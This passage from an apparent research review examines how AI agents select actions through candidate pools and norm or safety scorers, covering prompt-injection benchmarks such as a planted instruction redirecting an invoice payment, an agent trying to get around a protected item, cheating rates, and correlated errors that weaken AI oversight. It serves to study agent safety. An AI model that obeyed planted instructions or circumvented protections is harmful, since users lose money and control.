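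Some designs combine a pool of candidate actions with feedback. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes a web agent that simulates the outcomes of several actions and has a judge score them. If all the scores are low, the agent reads the judge's reasons, writes new candidates and keeps the best of the old and new ones. The judge's ability to foresee consequences limits any such system. *WebGuard* (2025) found that leading models of the time recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk web actions.

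*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that predicts the immediate and later consequences of each candidate action and discards actions above a risk threshold. If no candidates are left, the system gives the agent reasons and has it revise its plan. In the experiments, however, the agent proposed only one action at a time, so the results are evidence about feedback and replanning, not about choosing among candidates.

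On 100 computer tasks, the system raised compliance with safety policies from 87% to 99% and success from 22% to 35%. Its main purpose is to prevent delayed harm, such as when upgrading a computer's own copy of Python breaks other software that depends on it. The paper reports a 35% success rate on tasks with such risks, but its other figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%. Without the system, the agent completed 10 of those 44, so nearly all the extra successes came from tasks with immediate risks.

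### Comparing the proposal with an alternative

A checker that evaluates only one action can't determine whether a better one is available. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between the agent's proposal and an alternative. The model also tracks whether text came from the user and the developer or from outside. In their main example, the user wants an invoice paid to account B, but the document contains an instruction to send the money to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can name the recipient.

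In most of the tests, the alternative to a proposed action was to refuse it. On 707 tool calls from Mou and colleagues' benchmark, PROVISO missed 1 of 340 unsafe calls and blocked 5 of 367 safe ones. Mou and colleagues' own checker missed 33 unsafe calls and blocked 20 safe ones. But Yan and colleagues had fitted PROVISO to 5,769 other calls from the same benchmark, while Mou and colleagues' checker was trained on separate data.

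Only the AgentDojo test included two courses of action that could both complete the task. For each task, two agents with different defences against planted instructions ran to the end in a sandbox, a simulated environment that the researchers could reset. PROVISO then read both records and chose one.

| Choice | Attacked tasks completed safely, of 2,516 |
|---|---|
| Always the default run | 2,066 (82.1%) |
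| Always the alternative run | 2,034 (80.8%) |
| PROVISO | 2,147 (85.3%) |

In one case, a friend has overpaid for a shared dinner and the user wants to refund 4.00. The default agent stops to ask for today's date, while the other agent ignores a planted instruction and sends the refund. PROVISO picked the second run, although a norm score alone would give little reason to prefer it because neither run harms anyone.

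Choosing between the runs completed 81 more tasks than always using the better of the two, and attackers succeeded in only 7 of the 2,516 cases. Yan and colleagues note that PROVISO can't complete a task that neither run completes. We would need to know how many tasks had at least one successful run to tell how many of its 369 failures came from choosing the wrong run and how many from having no successful run to choose. The success rates can't be compared with those in *ToolSafe*, because Yan and colleagues used a different agent, Gemma 4 31B.

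The tests in both papers cover malicious requests and planted instructions, not social norms. A checker trained for that purpose in effect tests whether someone with authority requested the action. It could easily approve cancelling a colleague's booking, since the user did ask for the room and the calendar may allow the cancellation. The results are good evidence that feedback and alternatives can preserve usefulness, but a developer would need different training data to catch inconsiderate actions. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest using their risk cap to choose among tool calls, but what the cap catches also depends on what its risk score covers.

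### What simulated tools can show

Unlike ToolEmu, AgentDojo simulates tools with programs that keep track of accounts and messages, so researchers can check whether a payment went out and then restore the starting point. PROVISO's test needed this reset because it ran both alternatives before choosing one. With a real bank account, a payment made in the rejected run would already have gone through.

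In ToolEmu, a language model makes up each tool's reply, so researchers can test an agent on medical records or door locks without building the software, and dangerous situations come up often enough to study. But two agents with the same task may face different situations. In Wan and colleagues' to-do example, the ordinary agent found a protected item and tried to get around the protection. The LCO agent found only items it could not delete because they were linked to other work, so it never faced the same obstacle. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, though averaging over many cases reduces this problem.

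Harm rates also depend on how the simulator behaves. Wan and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool errors per run. The ordinary GPT-3.5 agent caused or attempted harm in 10% of runs with no errors, 32% with up to two and 8% with up to three. LCO's rate stayed between 0% and 6%. Its advantage was fairly stable, but an employer can't use the ordinary agent's rates to estimate how often an office assistant would cause harm.

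The grader is another weak point. In the LCO experiments, GPT-4o selected the actions and GPT-4 graded the runs. If both models overlook the same kind of harm, the selector will let it through and the grader will count the run as safe. Wan and colleagues checked GPT-4o's choices on a small set of decisions, and 92.5% of them matched the action that people had marked as best. This supports using GPT-4o as a selector, but it doesn't test GPT-4's grading of complete runs.

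Social harm is especially easy to miss because it often affects someone who doesn't appear in the record. If an assistant cancels a colleague's room booking, the calendar tool may return only a confirmation. The grader then has to infer that the colleague will arrive to find the room taken.

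## Measurements of candidate pools and of norm scorers

A count of harmful runs does not show whether the pool lacked a good action or the scorer rated a harmful action above a good one. Researchers have also measured pools and scorers separately, though mostly for purposes other than building agents with a selection step.

### How alike repeated samples are

Researchers usually measure variety by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model, at temperature 1.0 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an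 average similarity above 0.8. Responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Using responses from 43 of the original models, the researchers compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they distinguished ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence is real,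 but a similarity of 0.8 is poor evidence that two responses contain the same idea.

Embeddings are even less reliable for comparing actions. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, note that "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but have different effects. A model can also word the same action in many ways. Developers of agents should therefore count distinct actions rather than distinct sentences.

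Schaeffer and colleagues made a count of this kind for one request. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of all responses and in 85.1% of those that gave only one metaphor. Most of the rarer comparisons came from the 132 responses that offered several, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared as a response's only metaphor. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

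Suppose an agent's generator were equally repetitive and wrote its usual action 85% of the time. If each pool held ten independent draws, 80% of pools would contain at least one different action. But if the generator wrote the considerate action only 1% of the time, only about 10% of pools would include it.

### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then tune it to follow instructions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied the open Olmo 3 models' responses were at each stage of tuning, using 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The percentages below give variety in meaning as a share of the base model's.

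| Models | Change after imitating example answers | Change after preference tuning | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruction models | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning models learned from examples written by only two other models, while the instruction models' examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data matters as well as the training method. But the instruction models started from the first reasoning model, so the two rows are not independent experiments.

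On a story-writing task, the reasoning models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who only glanced at such a pool could easily mistake four phrasings of the same option for four different options.

Much of the base model's variety on one set of coding problems consisted of mistakes, so only 38% of the loss in variety remained when the researchers counted correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained. An agent benefits from the loss only when the actions its generator stops proposing are bad ones. Among the reasoning models, the loss was steepest on a set of conversations about contested values (78%) and a test of truthfulness (79%). Tuning does not always make a model too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models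 are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

People's taste for familiar text is another cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the response more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The researchers write the reward that a model learns from such ratings as

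r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y),

where π_base(y) is the base model's probability for response y. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. If developers then tune the model for this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the best solution is proportional to

π_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When two responses are equally good, the second factor cancels and the exponent γ widens the gap between their probabilities. Suppose the base model writes "find another room" 80% of the time and "ask the colleague to swap" 20% of the time, and people like both equally. With γ = 3, an invented value, these shares become 98.5% and 1.5%. The chance that ten draws include the swap at least once falls from 89% to 14%.

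### Temperature, lists and required kinds of action

If each action were a single token, sampling at temperature γ would reverse this sharpening exactly. Real actions have several tokens, and temperature changes the odds of each token separately, so the wording may become incoherent before the plan changes. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that a higher temperature made a base model's moves in simple games more varied but did not restore the variety lost in fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one, and 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above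 0.8.

Raising the temperature helped in one of Gurjar and colleagues' tests, in which Llama-3.1 8B had to choose 500 times among options with unknown chances of a reward. At temperatures of 0.7 and below, it picked the best option 10% of the time, and in 90% of runs it never picked that option in the second half. At 1.5, it picked the best option 67.5% of the time. The options were given in advance, so a random token could easily produce a different valid choice. The researchers' own method, which asks the model for a list of actions and drops any it has already tried in the same situation, picked the best option 70.3% of the time. In a text game, where the model has to write its own commands, this method raised another small model's score from 31.4% to 45.5%. These tests did not measure whether the extra actions were acceptable.

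Zhang, Yu and colleagues also use lists, asking the model for several responses with a probability for each, and optionally for responses with probabilities below 10%. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. But stating probabilities may not be the reason for the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all possible answers did about as well or better. In one of its comparisons, GPT-4o's first 50 answers covered 89.8% of the possible ones with a plain request and 84.3% when it also had to state probabilities.

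Rewording the request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. One, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised an embedding measure of variety by 175%. It also lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A developer who checked only the embeddings would have greatly overestimated the number of new options.

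A more reliable method is to choose in advance the kind of action each candidate must be. The program in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) chooses a kind and writes the opening words, and the model continues from them. Across seven models, this produced 95% more distinct outputs on average than repeated sampling. Listing the kinds in the prompt without enforcing them worked less well. An office assistant could start one candidate with "Ask the colleague" and another with "Find a different room", but someone has to think of those openings.

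Karouzos and colleagues argue that developers cannot restore lost variety only at the time of use. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that switching off the reasoning models write before answering does not restore it. They did not test lists or required openings, which seem to recover a good part of the variety that tuning removed, most clearly in creative tasks. For norm selection, a more useful test would count how many pools gain an acceptable action, because extra variety can also add bad actions, as it did when the prompt for AutoRT's robots required unusual tasks.

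### What generators tend to propose

A varied pool is still poor if most of the proposals have the same fault. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for one such fault, unsafe planning for robots. Each task describes a scene and the available actions in a formal language, and a program checks whether the plan works and whether it triggers a danger. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife, and the model has to infer the danger from a mention of a child near the table. The robot can complete the task by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe.

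Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to give a valid plan for only 0.4% of 1,044 hard tasks, but 28.7% of its plans were dangerous (the paper's abstract gives 28.3%). Four other models also gave valid plans for over 90% of the tasks. Among these five models, the share of valid plans that were safe ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. So a pool in which every plan works may still contain many dangerous plans, and a task score that only measures whether a plan works would not distinguish these from the safe ones.

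Larger open models planned much better but avoided danger only a little more often. Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-405B, the rate of valid plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the rate of plans that avoided danger rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. Three commercial reasoning models avoided danger more often, at 71% to 81%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Social norms were harder for the models than physical hazards. Seven models attempted all 12,279 tasks in the full benchmark, and the researchers sorted the tasks by how many models failed to complete them safely. Tasks that risked a breach of privacy, trust or social norms made up 18.4% of those that no model failed and 40.0% of those that all seven failed. In one such task, the risk is that a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. These tasks needed shorter plans than the physical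 ones, so complexity doesn't explain the difference. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suggest that a robot can detect a spill or a collision with a sensor, but has to infer whether people consent and whether the timing is right.

The safe plan typically needs one more action than the dangerous one. If an agent uses a plan's likelihood as its task score without correcting for length, the score will tend to favour the dangerous plan because it is shorter.

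These rates are for single plans, so they do not give the coverage of a pool. If Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had a 28.7% chance of writing a dangerous plan on every task, four independent plans would all be dangerous in about 0.7% of tasks. If instead it always failed on the same 28.7% of tasks, four plans would be no better than one. The true rate is probably in between, and measuring it would require several plans per task. The researchers also chose the hard tasks because models tended to fail them, so the danger rate in ordinary work should be lower.

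A generator that usually behaves well can still write a harmful action occasionally. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* introduces BOA, a program that looks for such actions by searching instead of sampling. It works as follows:

1. BOA extends the model's output four tokens at a time and keeps several continuations at each point, which form a tree.
2. It drops any branch that is much less likely than a typical output of the same length. The user sets this limit.
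3. A judge model scores the branches for safety. BOA spreads out at first and later concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous.
4. When a branch contains a complete tool call, a simulated environment returns the result and the search continues from there.

BOA outputs a safety score, the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe sequences. The researchers ran BOA on 72 prompts from an agent safety benchmark, using four open models. On prompts where all four models had behaved safely with greedy decoding, the best average score was only 0.88. The search took two to six minutes per prompt.

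If a score of 0.88 meant that 12% of ordinary draws were unsafe on every such prompt, a pool of ten would contain at least one unsafe candidate 72% of the time, even though the single greedy run looked fine. That is probably an overestimate, because the paper also describes the score as the fraction of explored sequences that were safe, and a search that targets unsafe sequences will explore more of them. The paper compares BOA only with one greedy run per prompt, so we can't tell how many unsafe outputs it finds that ten or twenty samples would miss. The method would also be useful for searching for safe outputs, to check whether a generator that usually proposes unacceptable actions can produce an acceptable one.

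A generator that often misbehaves can leave the scorer with no good action to choose. In an invented example, one model cheats in 60% of runs and another in 1%, and each rate is the same on every task. Four independent runs would all involve cheating about 13% of the time for the first model and almost never for the second. Replacing the first model with the second could then reduce cheating more than any improvement to the scorer.

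### How often norm scorers are wrong

The early classifiers did well on easy cases. The RoBERTa model trained on ETHICS, which served as the filter in the *Jiminy Cricket* games, judged 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense items correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing, on a harder set from which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed items that were easy for models. If a generator already avoids obviously wrong actions, most of the actions it proposes will be hard to judge, so the lower figure may better indicate how accurate the scorer will be.

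Some of the accuracy on easy items comes from particular words. When given only the action, the classifier for *Moral Stories* was right 84% of the time, but this fell to 79% when Emelin and colleagues chose the test stories to limit telltale words. Adding the norm, the situation and the person's intention to the input removed most of this drop. An agent that sends its scorer only a command such as "cancel booking" doesn't get this benefit.

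Ammanabrolu and colleagues had people check the labels in the text games, and these checkers agreed with the labels on whether an act was good or bad only 67% of the time. An oracle scorer that uses those labels is perfect by the game's standard, but its judgments would often differ from an ordinary person's.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent language models on 1,000 household actions, half of them safe. The same action can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, whether a robot can safely wipe a stove burner depends on whether the burner is hot. Each model read a full written description of the scene. The last column below is an added calculation, not a result from the paper. It uses the measured error rates to show what share of the candidates that pass would be unsafe if four out of five candidates in the pool were unsafe.

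| Scorer | Accuracy | Safe actions passed | Unsafe actions caught | Unsafe share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 84.0% | 97.4% | 11% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 88.2% | 77.3% | 99.2% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 78.6% | 96.4% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 88.6% | 72.2% | 56% |

Qwen3-32B is the most accurate scorer, but about a quarter of the actions it passes from this pool would be unsafe. Gemini-3-pro is less accurate overall but far better at rejecting dangerous actions. It also rejects more than a fifth of the safe ones, though a pool can make up for this because the agent needs only one safe candidate to pass. With three safe candidates and independent errors, Gemini-3-pro would reject all three about 1% of the time. If the three are rewordings of one action, however,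 it will probably reject all or none of them, so variety is useful even when every candidate is acceptable.

The test favours the scorers in some ways. The descriptions state every relevant fact, such as whether a plate is metal, and the prompt includes a safety reminder. The labels come from rules for 41 physical hazards, which leave much less room for dispute than social norms do. Even so, most models caught a smaller share of high-severity hazards, such as a sponge in a running microwave, than of the most severe ones.

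### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

Taking the highest score favours candidates that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and used the smaller ones to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses. As N grew, the true judge's rating of the chosen response first rose and could then fall. The curve was close to

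R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator, and α and β depend on the scorer. The rating peaks at d = α / (2β). Larger scorers with more training data generally had higher peaks.

An agent's risk depends on where the peak lies relative to its pool size. By the usual formula, four candidates give d = 0.8, ten give 1.2 and 60,000 give 3.2. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, so an agent with ten is in no danger. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak is at about 12 candidates. A moderate change in the scorer can therefore make a harmless pool size harmful.

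These experiments are several years old and concern written replies, with one model standing in for people. Later work on best-of-N also makes the curve look less dependable. Yano and colleagues' analysis suggests that the best N depends on a few wrong answers with high scores. If so, a smooth curve fitted to average quality would not reveal them.

Selection also gets harder once the obviously bad candidates are gone. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from language models, reward models and models prompted to act as judges. The correlation was markedly lower among responses that people rated about equally and among responses that they disagreed about. Part of the first drop occurs because any correlation shrinks when the range of quality narrows. An agent that uses a threshold to discard clearly unacceptable candidates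 narrows the range in the same way. If it then ranks the rest by norm score, it is using the score where it is least informative, which is a reason to rank them by task score or ask the user instead.

### Shared blind spots and the case for a separate scorer

A scorer's error rate on a test set can differ greatly from its error rate on one generator's proposals. Suppose there are 100 harmful actions that would each help with some task, and the generator filters out 90 of them as harmful, so only the other 10 reach the pool. Two scorers each miss 10 of the 100. The first misses actions at random, so on average it lets through one of the 10 in the pool. The second had the same training as the generator, so the 10 it misses could be the same 10 that the generator missed, and then it lets through all of them.

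This could easily happen within one family of models, because its members often share training data, tuning methods and examples written by the same teacher models. If those examples rarely mention anyone except the user, a generator trained on them may propose writing in a manager's name without considering the colleague, and a scorer trained on them may overlook the colleague too. In the AutoRT results, the filter was worse at catching the mistakes of a generator given the same rules, which is consistent with a shared blind spot.

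Direct measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did large, accurate models from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. Neither study tested social norms, and a wrong exam answer is different from an overlooked harm, but the findings undermine the assumption that a scorer from another company will make independent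 errors.

There is also evidence that a generator can recognise some of its own mistakes. In Farag and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B caught 91.8% of unsafe actions as a judge, yet only about half of its own plans for household tasks were free of hazards, even with the best prompts. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulated kitchens. Given a written description of each scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards when asked about them but acted to remove only 60.1%. For tripping hazards on the floor, it recognised 76.5% and removed 11.8%. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples. If a model fails mainly because it does not use what it knows while planning, even a second copy of the same model could help as a scorer.

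How much a hazard judgment helps depends on what the agent does with it. Farag and colleagues had models look for hazards in their own plans and revise them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of plans that were both successful and safe rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. With GPT-5-mini, it fell from 53.1% to 48.2%, because the revised plans were safer but completed fewer tasks. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues used separate agents to recognise hazards and to deal with them, and performance improved only slightly. In their design, the acting model could still proceed despite the warning, whereas an agent with a selection step can block a flagged action.

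However, refusing an unsafe action does not provide a safe one. In one of the kitchen scenes, a phone is in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. A scorer can reject "turn on the tap", but the robot can wash the knife safely only if one of the candidate actions is to remove the phone first. A stronger scorer is therefore of limited use with a weak generator, as Bhandari and colleagues' terminal experiments suggested.

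A separate scorer therefore helps most when the pool already contains a good action and the scorer uses information that the generator did not. That information need not come from a more capable model. The office assistant's scorer could check the calendar to see who made the booking, or apply a written rule that messages must carry the sender's real name. Both checks would catch a harm that two similar models might overlook, and a developer can test either one without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related.
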